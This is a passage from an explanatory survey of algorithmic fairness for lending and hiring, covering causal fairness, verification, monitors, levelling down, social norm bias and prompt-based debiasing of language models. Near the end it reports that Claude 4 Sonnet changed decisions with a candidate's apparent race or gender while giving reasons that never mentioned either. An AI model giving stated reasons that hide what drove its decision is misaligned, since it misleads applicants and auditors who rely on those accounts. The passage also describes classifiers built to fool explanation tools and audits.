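Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness amounts to equal selection rates. The income example illustrates one half of the argument. If *U* has the same distribution among men and women, any rule based only on *U* approves the same share of each.

The other half is more doubtful. Suppose a lender approves women in the top half of the distribution of *U* and men in the bottom half. It approves 50% of each group, but everybody would get the opposite decision if their gender were different. Silva, who helped devise counterfactual fairness, generalizes this counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). For any predictor that satisfies equal selection rates without regard to causes, a critic can find a causal model that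 fits the data and under which the predictor is counterfactually unfair. Rosenblatt's preferred goal, keeping people in the same order within their group, would rule out the lender's policy.

Silva's reply also shows a weakness in counterfactual fairness. If many causal models fit the same data, no one can tell from the data whether a lender complies. Kusner and colleagues accept this and advise treating the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) offers a sampling method for estimating counterfactual probabilities that the data do not uniquely determine, and applies it to COMPAS scores by race, age and sex.

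### Permitted and forbidden paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids every route by which gender affects a decision, including some that most people accept. For example, if gender affects strength, a fire service that tests applicants' strength violates counterfactual fairness, even if the job requires all the strength being tested. Path-specific fairness forbids only some of these routes.

The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with more applicants per place. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain that causal theorists separate two paths, one from sex to choice of department to admission and another directly from sex to admission. To isolate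 the direct effect, the analyst changes sex while holding the department fixed.

In the earlier fire-service example, 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women can do the lifting the job requires. Suppose the service hires all 80 of those men but only 30 of the 40 women, a gap of 50 percentage points in hiring rates. If it treated women as it treats men, with their strength unchanged, it would hire ten more women. The direct path therefore accounts for 10 points of the gap, and the path through strength accounts for the other 40. A constraint that forbids only the direct path would require the service to hire those ten women, but not to equalise hiring rates.

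The split depends on whose strength the analyst holds fixed. If 80 of the women could do the lifting and the service still rejected a quarter of them, the direct path would account for 20 points and strength for 30. Anyone who sets a numerical limit on the forbidden effect has to say which calculation applies.

Suppose the service also has a minimum height that the job does not require. This creates another path, from gender to height to hiring. The service can block it by dropping the height rule and keeping the strength test. A strength test that is harder than the job requires also creates a forbidden path, even though the job does require some strength. Grabowicz warns that employers can introduce irrelevant requirements under the pretext of business necessity, and that learning algorithms can find such proxies automatically.

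Deciding which paths to permit takes moral or legal judgment as well as facts. The lender's data help with career breaks, since people with a break repaid as often as others in the same band. Income is harder to judge. It affects whether someone can repay, but women may earn less partly because employers discriminate against them. If the lender permits the path through income, that discrimination affects its loans, but if it forbids the path, it may lend to people who cannot afford the repayments.

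Complete knowledge of the graph may not be necessary. According to *FairPFN* (2025), which presents a model for causal fairness on tabular data, a later framework by Plecko and Bareinboim sorts variables into broad roles instead. It measures a protected attribute's direct effect, its indirect effect through other variables, and a spurious effect, which is an association that arises without the attribute causing the outcome, for instance because both depend on a third factor.

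Even the existence of a causal path can be uncertain. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three standard methods for inferring causal graphs to the same Adult data. The first found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect ones, through variables such as marital status and weekly hours. The second found a much sparser graph that still had a direct path. The third left the relationship unresolved, with no fully directed path from sex to salary. An auditor who used only the third method might report that it had identified no causal effect of sex, which a careless reader would take to mean that there is none. Zanna and colleagues propose that audits state whether each causal conclusion is stable, depends on particular assumptions or remains unresolved.

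### The objection that gender is not a detachable cause

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to representing gender as a node in a causal graph. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that someone could in principle change one arrow without changing the others. In the Berkeley graph, this lets an analyst imagine women choosing mathematics as often as men while sex keeps its usual effect on admissions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this makes sense because, in their view, patterns such as who studies mathematics are part of what sex is as a social status, not effects of a separate trait.

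They compare it with being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not an effect of some inner Catholic property that would remain unchanged if all Catholics gave up the belief. An individual Catholic can drop a belief, just as an individual woman can study mathematics, but changing the pattern for everyone changes the category.

They also ask why sex discrimination is worse than an admissions officer's dislike of attached earlobes. They answer that people of different sexes face different prospects in many parts of life, whereas people with different earlobes do not. The indirect paths therefore help explain why the direct path matters. If that is right, an analyst who tests only the direct effect has removed part of what made the treatment discriminatory. They propose diagramming what constitutes a category before debating which treatment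 of it is wrong.

Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating sex as a cause. They regard "changing someone's sex" as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all at once is not. For example, researchers can change the name on a job application. Others have suggested that the cause is the perception of a trait, or a signal of it, rather than the trait itself.

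Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, find these answers insufficient, because the perception of a socially constructed trait is just as hard to separate from names, education and the rest. They focus on race but also apply their solution to gender. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is red and because it is crimson. The two explanations belong to separate models at different levels of detail, and no single graph needs both. Gender can likewise be a high-level summary of many lower-level features. Changing gender then means changing some of those features, and the summary is useful to the extent that different ways of changing them have similar effects.

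Someone still has to choose which features to vary along with gender, and Mossé and colleagues conclude that this choice is partly normative. They imagine a hiring experiment in which a male and a female actor have the same qualifications and both wear makeup and a skirt. Only gender differs, yet few people would accept this as a fair test of how the employer treats men and women.

For an automated lender, the objection is weaker against some tests than others. Anyone with access to the program can change its inputs, which are fields on a form, so the finding that replacing career-break entries at random changes 11% of decisions does not depend on any theory of gender. Counterfactual fairness is more vulnerable to the objection because it requires knowing what a particular woman's whole file would have contained if she had been a man. Path-specific fairness has the same difficulty for each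 path it allows.

### Proofs about a model

The tests described so far examine a sample of cases or rely on estimates. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program satisfies a requirement for every input, or for every population of a stated kind. The proof's relevance depends on the requirement and the description of the population.

FairSquare, which Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues introduced in 2017, proves statements about groups. The user supplies the decision program, a requirement such as "the impact ratio is at least 0.8", and a second program that describes the distribution of applicants' features. FairSquare divides the space of possible applicants into regions where the decision is known and adds up their probabilities. It can reach a proof before it has covered every region. For example, if it has shown that the lender approves between 48% and 53% of women and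 between 68% and 71% of men, the ratio cannot exceed 53/68, or about 0.78, which is below 0.8 and therefore proves a violation.

The proof would certify the lender's unconstrained rule for a population in which women fell into the four repayment bands in the same proportions as men, because the rule would approve 70% of each group. That certificate would be mathematically correct but irrelevant to the lender's actual applicants.

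FairSquare worked on decision trees and very small neural networks. VeriFair, by Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), handled a network more than 100,000 times larger than any that earlier fairness verifiers had managed. It draws simulated applicants until it has enough evidence for a verdict, so the verdict has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can choose. By a standard bound, about 119,000 simulated applicants are enough to estimate an approval rate to within one percentage point, with a one in ten billion chance of error. That number is the same for a model of any size, as long as the model can be run.

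Fairify (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) checks whether two possible people who differ only in a protected attribute could receive different decisions. It compares individuals, and needs no description of the population. It divides the possible inputs into parts, removes neurons that have no effect within a part, and gives the smaller problem to a solver. For each part, the solver proves that no such pair exists, finds one, or runs out of time. Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 neural networks. FairQuant (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2025) is faster and can also report the percentage of possible people whose decisions are provably unaffected by the protected attribute.

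A Fairify proof amounts to a flip test on every possible applicant record, so the lender's model satisfies it trivially. To guarantee anything about proxies, the requirement being proved would have to cover them explicitly, and guaranteeing counterfactual fairness would take a causal model.

Up to 2025, exhaustive fairness proofs mostly covered networks that process tables with a few dozen columns. Many credit-scoring models are no larger, so the hypothetical lender could realistically ask for such a proof. Large language models are far too large for these methods, with billions of parameters and any text as possible input. They can be tested on samples instead, but someone would have to decide which texts are representative.

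### Monitors and shields

A run-time monitor uses real decisions, so it does not require assumptions about the population. After each decision, it updates an estimate, such as the gap in approval rates, and its margin of error. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues tested monitors in 2023 on simulated lending and college admissions, and each update took less than a millisecond.

A monitor still needs assumptions to support any conclusion about future decisions. Henzinger and colleagues assume that the monitored process follows fixed but unknown probabilities. If the lender changes its model in June, an estimate pooled over the whole year describes neither version. Checking after every decision also increases false alarms, as testing many branches does, so a monitor's margins have to be wider than an ordinary 95% interval.

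A fairness shield overrides a model's decisions to limit unfairness. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) designed shields that guarantee such a limit over a fixed number of decisions, with the lowest expected penalty for intervening. Suppose a lender's approval rates for men and women may differ by at most 10 percentage points after every 20 applicants. After 19 applicants, the lender has approved six of ten men and four of nine women, and the model would refuse the last applicant, a woman. Refusing her would leave rates of 60% and 40%, so the shield approves her, which makes the gap exactly 10 points. If the lender had approved only three of the first nine women, approving the tenth would still leave a 20-point gap. The shield therefore has to plan ahead, using a forecast of future applicants to choose the overrides likely to carry the smallest penalty.

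The guarantee covers the actual decisions, whereas most constrained training guarantees only that rates will be close to equal in the long run. But when there are few applicants, the rule can require absurd decisions. If 19 men and one woman apply, the lender can keep the gap within 10 points only by approving her and at least 18 of the men, or by refusing her and at least 18 of the men. A shield may also treat two identical women differently because they applied on different days. It also needs each applicant's gender at decision time, which raises the same legal problem as separate thresholds. Meta's system for housing ads avoids part of this problem by leaving individual users' gender out of its bid adjustments.

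### Systems built to look neutral

Many auditors rely on explanation tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, describe how these tools can reveal that a system relies on gender or a proxy for it. They discuss an algorithm of Austria's public employment service that predicted job seekers' chances of finding work and lowered its estimate if they were female. An explanation can reveal the weight given to gender, but it cannot determine whether the data misrepresent women's chances, which would call for correcting the system, or accurately reflect an unjust labour market, which would call for changes outside it.

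Such explanations can also be false. Most tools run a model on artificial cases and summarise its responses. In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that someone could build a classifier that discriminated against real people while two popular explanation tools attributed its decisions to harmless features. Audits that rely on test cases have a similar weakness if the operator can tell a test from a real application. Examining the program helps, but Datta and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can evade their method too, because it depends on how the program is written.

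These results mean that a clean explanation is weak evidence when the operator has a reason to mislead, but they do not show that lenders commonly deceive their auditors. Fahimi and colleagues add that explanations help only if the operator provides them and the recipients have the resources to act on them.

An auditor who cannot assume good faith therefore needs more than a demonstration. The auditor can compare outcomes using records of real decisions, checked against what applicants were told, rather than relying on the operator's test cases. Submitting realistic applications that the operator cannot recognise as tests makes it harder for the operator to behave well only during the audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits also need access to a model's internal workings and to information about how its developer built it. For a lender, that would include the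 training labels, the code that turns scores into decisions, and a way to confirm that the audited version is the one in use. Confidentiality agreements can protect trade secrets and applicants' data, but the lender would still have to give outsiders access.

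## What the constraint costs and what it leaves in place

A fairness constraint removes some of the lender's options and adds none, so with the same information it cannot raise the lender's expected gain. It lowers the gain if the most profitable policy violates the constraint, which is why requiring equal selection rates reduces the gain from 120 units to 110. The same reasoning applies to accuracy only if the model is already as good as it can be and the labels are correct.

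### When a loss is unavoidable

Equal selection rates would have a cost even for a lender that predicted repayment perfectly. The gap between men's and women's selection rates would still be 8 points, the difference in base rates. To close it, the lender would have to refuse 40 men who would repay, at a cost of 16 units, or lend to 40 women who would default, at a cost of 24. Equal error rates would cost this lender nothing, because it would make no errors.

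No real lender predicts that well, and better information can both raise the gain and narrow the gap. Suppose the lender starts collecting rent records and learns that half of the 150 women in the 0.5 band have a 0.8 chance of repaying and the other half a 0.2 chance, but learns nothing new about the men. It would approve the 75 women with the higher chance, which would raise its gain to 135 units and cut the gap to 5 points. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, accepts that a loss is inevitable if even the most accurate model has different errors for different groups. But it cites work that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the existing data.

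Wilms and Heitz prove that the best achievable combinations of gain and fairness depend on the population, the payoffs and the fairness measure, not on how engineers build the system. To find them, an analyst needs only the distribution of repayment probabilities within each group. If a lender equalised selection rates and gained only 105 units, the analyst could show that the lender's method, not the rule, caused 5 of the 15 units it had lost.

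### When the labels are wrong

Engineers usually measure accuracy against the same kind of label used to train the model. If those labels are biased, a better model can score lower. A model that copies the loan officers' refusals over career breaks is 100% accurate against the label "approved by an officer". The model trained on repayment is 93% accurate against that label, although it earns the lender more and has a smaller gap in selection rates.

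A constraint can sometimes undo such a bias. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study two groups for which the best possible classifier approves the same share of each and errs equally often on both, so the base rates are equal. They then corrupt one group's training data by discarding some people with good outcomes or relabelling their outcomes as bad.

Suppose two-thirds of the women whom the best classifier would approve repay their loans. If the records wrongly list more than a quarter of the women who repaid as defaulters, fewer than half of the women in this group are recorded as having repaid. A model trained for accuracy is then most accurate on these records if it refuses them all. Requiring equal true-positive rates rules this out, because the women's rate would be zero and the men's would not.

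The best classifier still meets the requirement on the corrupted data. The corruption removes good labels at random from women who repaid, so those who keep theirs are a representative sample, and the classifier approves the same share of them as before. Blum and Stangl prove that training under this constraint recovers the best classifier if the labels are not too noisy and the uncorrupted group is large enough. The second condition matters because refusing all the men and all the women would also equalise the rates. Requiring equal error rates or equal selection rates recovers the best classifier under narrower conditions.

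*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data, as long as the most accurate classifier is itself fair and is robust in a technical sense. Nobody can confirm from corrupted data alone that the most accurate classifier is fair, so the argument needs outside evidence about the two groups. The argument does not help the lender if its repayment labels are accurate and the true base rates are 68% and 60%.

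Even a small bias in the labels is worth worrying about. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) relabelled some of a disadvantaged group's good outcomes as bad before training. This harmed the fairness of the resulting models considerably more than reducing the group's numbers in the data did.

### What experiments find

Measured losses range from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied systems that allocate limited resources, such as social services meant to keep people out of jail. They found negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in several policy areas, regardless of the amount of resources or the relative size of the groups.

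At the other extreme, Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used group-specific thresholds to equalise error rates by race, by sex and by the two combined in four US census tasks. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points. Part of that loss comes from the measure, because a model can score well on plain accuracy by predicting the more common outcome. When Tomar gave both outcomes equal weight, the loss was 5.7 points. Exact equality among many small groups is also a much stricter requirement than equality between men and women.

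The size of the loss also depends on which rule is chosen. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares 13 alternatives to ordinary training on a collection of celebrity photographs. The method that did most to equalise error rates lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6%, while the one that did most to equalise selection rates lowered it to 80.3%. In general, the loss depends on how many decisions the rule changes and how far those people's scores are from the threshold. The lender has to change 100 decisions and loses 0.1 units on each, for a total of 10 units. If the affected applicants had scores of 0.59 and 0.61, it would lose only 1 unit in total.

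### Who pays

The lender loses 10 units whether it approves 100 more women from the 0.5 band, refuses 100 men from the 0.7 band, or does 50 of each. But the first option increases the number of approved applicants by 100, the second reduces it by 100, and the third leaves it unchanged.

| | 100 more women | 100 fewer men | 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate for both genders | 70% | 50% | 60% |
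| Loans | 700 | 500 | 600 |
| Loans repaid | 530 | 410 | 470 |
| Defaults | 170 | 90 | 130 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| Lender's gain | 110 units | 110 units | 110 units |

The unconstrained policy also gets 72% of decisions right, so the first option costs the lender money but doesn't reduce accuracy. But small factors could lead the lender to prefer the second. For example, if each loan costs 0.01 units to administer, refusing 100 men becomes the cheapest option because it leaves the fewest loans to administer.

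Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that ordinary practice in the field encourages that option, which is called levelling down. An equality requirement doesn't specify the level at which the groups must be equal, and engineers choose the most accurate classifier that meets it. Changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least, so the higher group's level falls while the lower group's rises.

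Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used software toolkit, on the Adult census data. Equalising selection rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. To show why lowering one group's rate matters, they imagine a cancer-screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. The hospital can flag more Black patients for follow-up, though this will cause some false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it by flagging fewer white patients, but that leaves more of their cancers undetected and does nothing for Black patients.

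Reporting only the gap hides such losses. In the celebrity photographs, the method that did best on error rates also narrowed the accuracy gap between groups from 6.8 points to 5.9, but accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 83.8% to 83.2%. In Tomar's experiments, the worst-off combination of race and sex lost as much accuracy as the whole population. Tomar adds that an auditor with a sensible limit on lost accuracy would reject nearly all of these models. When group thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within one point of the original in only 1.7% of cases.

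Lowering the higher group's rate is sometimes justified. If the lender has capital for only 600 loans, it cannot lend to 50 more women without refusing 50 men, so the change redistributes loans instead of wasting them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this for scarce goods such as college sports funding. They also describe a county in Oregon that stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry. The county levelled down temporarily to hasten equal rights, but levelling down by a classifier is usually not part of such a plan.

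#### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group. Lowering the men's rate doesn't help the lender meet a minimum for women, so the incentive to level down disappears. If the board requires at least 70% for each gender, the smallest change that complies is to approve 100 more women and leave men's approvals unchanged. When they tried this on the Adult data, women's selection rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together.

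A minimum below 70% would leave a gap between the selection rates. At 60%, the lender would approve 50 more women and gain 115 units, with selection rates of 70% for men and 60% for women. Someone who objects to inequality as such would not accept this. The board would also have to defend the particular minimum it chose, which it would not have to do under a rule of equality.

The same idea works when the harm comes from a drop in the total. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates an advertising platform under a fairness rule. When competition between advertisers had large knock-on effects, the platform complied by showing men fewer ads, and women gained nothing. Requiring the platform to show as many ads in total as before prevented this. After testing Meta's housing ads, Imana and colleagues recommend that future rules on ad delivery explicitly address this risk.

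### Reordering people within each gender

Where the law rules out separate thresholds, engineers can use gender while training the classifier and withhold it afterwards, as in the reductions approach. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that a classifier required to select more women without gender as an input will, as a side effect, favour people who resemble women on its other features.

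In a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, men had 11 years of experience on average and women had five. Past employers had used a rule based only on experience. Women also tended to have longer hair, and the constrained classifier brought their hiring rate to 105% of men's by giving credit for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old rule would have hired, and it accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

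The lender could likewise end up favouring applicants who have taken career breaks, which its officers used to count against them. Suppose 40% of women and 10% of men in every band have taken a break, and the board accepts a gap of 9 points. The most profitable policy that meets this limit without using gender approves everyone in the 0.5 band who has taken a break, which adds 60 women and five men. It still refuses the other 90 women in the band, who are just as likely to repay. This costs the lender 6.5 units. With a separate threshold for women, the lender could reach the same gap by approving any 55 women from the band, at a cost of 5.5 units.

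Lipton and colleagues then used about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "rejected". The available features revealed little about gender. Even so, when the researchers applied the constraint, five of the 43 applicants who lost their places were women, each with features more typical of men. Many of those who gained places were men with features more typical of women.

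| Admissions classifier | Women's admission rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 71.4% |
| Constrained in training, blind afterwards | 77.6% |
| Separate thresholds, same accuracy as the constrained classifier | 78.3% |
| Separate thresholds, less than one point less accurate | About 100% |

The constrained method could not exceed 77.6% on these data. Lipton and colleagues also prove that no blind classifier can beat separate thresholds at the same selection rates. Separate thresholds can also guarantee that no woman loses a place she would otherwise have had.

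*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how a constrained classifier used in graduate admissions could increase the gender imbalance between subfields over time. The classifier may favour applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. This would put women who apply to work in mostly male subfields at a disadvantage.

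A blind classifier's reordering is not always arbitrary. If officers unfairly marked people down for career breaks, giving credit for breaks may restore a more accurate order. In the admissions experiment, though, the researchers had changed women's labels at random, so no other feature identified the applicants who had lost out. Arbitrary reordering also disappears if the other features reveal gender completely. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a classifier that has no access to the protected attribute but still ends up with separate thresholds. Lipton and colleagues think such a classifier should be as legally suspect as one that uses gender openly.

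### Social norm bias

Separate thresholds don't change how people rank within their gender. That is an advantage if the ranking reflects merit, but it also preserves any bias in the ranking. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured one such bias in *Social Norm Bias* (2021), which favours women who conform to masculine norms in mostly male occupations.

They used 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text. Recruiters could use such a classifier to decide who sees a job. The researchers took gender from the pronouns "she" and "he", then removed pronouns, names and titles before training. They measured the bias in three steps:

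1. They trained a second model to predict whether a biography had used "she" or "he". Its estimated probability of "she" served as a score for how closely the writing followed feminine norms. Men and women had equal weight within each occupation, so the model could not succeed just by recognising, say, that most nurses are women.
2. Within each occupation, they took only the women and computed the rank correlation between this score and the classifier's confidence in their true occupation. A negative figure for software engineers would mean that the classifier recognised female engineers more readily if their biographies read like men's.
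3. They computed the rank correlation between these 28 figures and the share of women in each occupation. The result, *ρ*, is positive if the classifier favours masculine writing in mostly male occupations and feminine writing in mostly female ones. Without social norm bias, the figures in the second step would all be zero.

The second model predicted the pronoun correctly 68% of the time. To check that it had learned recognisable gender norms, the researchers compared its word weights with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine 600 words are. The correlation was 0.68.

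They then tried several interventions. The table gives the results for classifiers that represented each biography by the average of its word embeddings. The gap is a kind of average, across occupations, of the difference between men's and women's true-positive rates.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Gap | *ρ* | *ρ* without job-related words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds after training | 97% | 0 points | 0.85 | 0.60 |
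| Separate classifier for each gender | 94% | 6.0 points | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Reweighting before training | 94% | 6.1 points | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Reductions | 88% | 3.5 points | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training | 97% | 15 points | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Group thresholds closed the gap completely but left *ρ* exactly as it was with no intervention. A lower threshold for women lets more women through, but in the order the classifier already ranked them, and *ρ* depends only on that ranking. A check of the explicit norm, equal true-positive rates, would therefore show full compliance even though the classifier still followed the implicit norm that an engineer's biography should sound like a man's.

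Adversarial training penalises the classifier when a second model correctly infers gender from its predictions. It reduced the bias most but left the largest gap between men and women. The reductions method did fairly well on both measures but lost accuracy. With a simpler representation based on word counts, adversarial training lowered *ρ* from 0.80 to 0.41, while none of the other methods got it below 0.74.

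Some words are both gendered and relevant to an occupation. "Computer" is slightly masculine in these data, but it can legitimately help a classifier identify software engineers. Cheng and colleagues therefore recalculated each occupation's gender score without the words that were characteristic of that occupation among both women and men. The last column of the table shows that the pattern weakened but persisted under group thresholds.

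In the most capable classifier tested, which used BERT, a language model from 2018, *ρ* was 0.46 with group thresholds but about zero without the job-related words. This classifier may have relied on gendered style only where it was informative about the job. Today's language models are far more capable than BERT, so the size of the bias in these experiments is a poor guide to current systems. *ρ* also does not measure how many decisions change. It can be high even when few women are rejected, because a classifier that is confident about nearly every woman can still rank them by style.

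The result qualifies the case for group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt found that these thresholds gave the best balance of accuracy and equal error rates, but neither measure depends on which women the classifier accepts. Thresholds preserve the order within each gender, which Lipton and colleagues consider an advantage and Cheng and colleagues a flaw. Which view is right for a lender depends on whether its scores rank women by their chance of repaying or partly by their resemblance to past borrowers.

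### Delayed effects

Counting approvals treats every loan as a benefit to the borrower, but a default can leave someone worse off than a refusal. Liu and colleagues model this through changes in credit scores. If repayment raises a borrower's score by *u* points and default lowers it by *d*, a loan to someone with repayment probability *p* changes the score on average by

*pu* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

This is negative when *p* is below *d* / (*u* + *d*). Additional approvals below that point lower the average credit score of the group they favour.

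Suppose repayment adds 80 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 100. The borrower then breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.56, and the lender at 0.6. Liu and colleagues assume that the lender's break-even point is higher because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only interest. Under this assumption, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score.

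Without the constraint, the average score among the 500 women rises by 20.2 points. Each loan in the 0.5 band lowers the borrower's expected score by 10 points, so approving 100 more women from that band reduces the average rise to 18.2. Liu and colleagues call this "relative harm" because the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would have without the constraint. They reserve "active harm" for cases where the average falls.

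Active harm is impossible with these figures, since the average would rise by 8 points even if the lender approved every woman. It becomes possible when a group has fewer good borrowers. Suppose approving women at the men's unconstrained rate would lower the women's average score. Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal approval rates then causes active harm if women are a small enough share of all applicants. Men then bring in most of the profit, so the lender keeps their approval rate high and raises the women's to match.

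Requiring equal true-positive rates sometimes avoids this harm. But it can also lead the lender to approve fewer women than it would without any rule, if women start with a lower selection rate but a higher true-positive rate than men. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither rule is better in general.

They also show that the case for constraints is stronger when the lender underestimates a group. If the women in the 0.5 band actually repay 60% of the time, an extra loan raises the borrower's expected score by 8 points and costs the lender nothing. This could happen in practice, since the model that Coots and colleagues trained without gender overestimated the risk of lending to women.

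The model may understate the benefits of approval. It assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average, and it leaves out any benefit from how the borrower uses the money, such as starting a business. It also covers only one round of decisions. Liu and colleagues cite Hu and Chen's labour-market model, in which a temporary requirement of equal selection rates leads to a lasting fair outcome.

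## When the rule is given to a language model in words

Employers and lenders now also use language models, which process CVs and loan applications as ordinary text. Someone who wants such a model to ignore gender usually says so in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the application. If the hypothetical lender replaces its classifier with a language model and adds "do not consider gender" to every request, it has stated an explicit norm without imposing a constraint on the model.

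A constrained classifier has to keep the gap within a fixed limit. With a prompt, the decision is

*D* = *M*(instruction, application),

where *M* is a model that another company has already trained. The instruction is just one more input. It changes the probability that the answer is "yes", perhaps in the right direction, but no step of the calculation measures the gap or rejects an answer that widens it. In effect, the lender has added a penalty without knowing the coefficient.

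A model that reads one application per request has no record of how many men and women it has approved, so it cannot deliberately keep selection rates equal. It could in principle ignore gender, since that does not require comparing applicants. But the applicant's name is still in the text, and what the model has learned to do with names can affect its decision despite the instruction. It learned this partly from text that people wrote and partly from later training in which people rated its answers.

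### Prompts that seemed to work

Early results were encouraging. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a now-obsolete model from their own company, Anthropic. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions about decisions such as loans, job offers and visas, and kept 70 in which "yes" was good for the person. They then varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts. They measured each answer in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of "yes", and compared each group with 60-year-old white men. A difference of 1 would raise a 50% probability of "yes" to 73%.

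Without instructions about bias, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavored people over 60. When the researchers added either a statement that discrimination was illegal or a request to ignore the demographic details, the average difference fell to about 0.15, enough to change a probability of 50% to 54%. The answers still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instructions did not seem to distort the decisions much.

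Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, adapted 65 of these scenarios and added a version of each that mentioned neither race nor gender. They could then measure how far each answer was from the one the same model gave without that information. The table shows the average distance in log-odds for two older models.

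| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, though both models still favored Black people. They also changed how readily the models said "yes" to anybody. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men when given no instruction and women when told to answer as if it didn't know.

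These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because a correlation stays high if an instruction pushes all the answers in the same direction, and Tamkin and colleagues had no blind answers to compare with. The difference still matters to applicants, because an instruction can make a lender's statistics look more equal while making individual decisions less like those of a lender that never knew the applicant's gender.

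### Prompts that stop working

The prompts in these experiments were short and artificial. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started from a simple set-up in which a model reads a CV and decides whether to offer an interview. They used 111 real CVs from information technology, changed the names and pronouns, and tried four different warnings against bias. In this setting, the gaps were close to zero.

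They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and the job's location. In some tests they also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. With the same warnings in place, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favor of Black and female candidates. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. The then-current models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

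When Karvonen and Marks removed all of the company's own language about diversity from the description of Meta, the gaps stayed about the same, which suggests that this language did not cause them. They also could not predict which additions would cause problems. When they asked the models to give reasons before answering, the racial gap in the Meta test disappeared, but it came back once they asked for only the best candidates.

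The models' stated reasons did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and it never mentioned either as a reason. It accepted one CV under the name Tamika Williams, describing the candidate's government experience as transferable, but rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, partly on the grounds that a military and government background might not suit a technology company.

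*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of rule that the lender adopted. The researchers converted 60 American CVs to the standard Japanese format and submitted each under 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap was then 0.14 points, which was not a statistically significant reduction. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might do better, but an employer would have to test it.

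### Editing the model's representation of gender

Karvonen and Marks propose changing the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. Gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. The method has four steps, repeated at every layer:

1. Run the model on texts about men and texts about women, and average the activations for each.
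2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a direction *u* of length 1.
3. Measure how far each average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint *b*.
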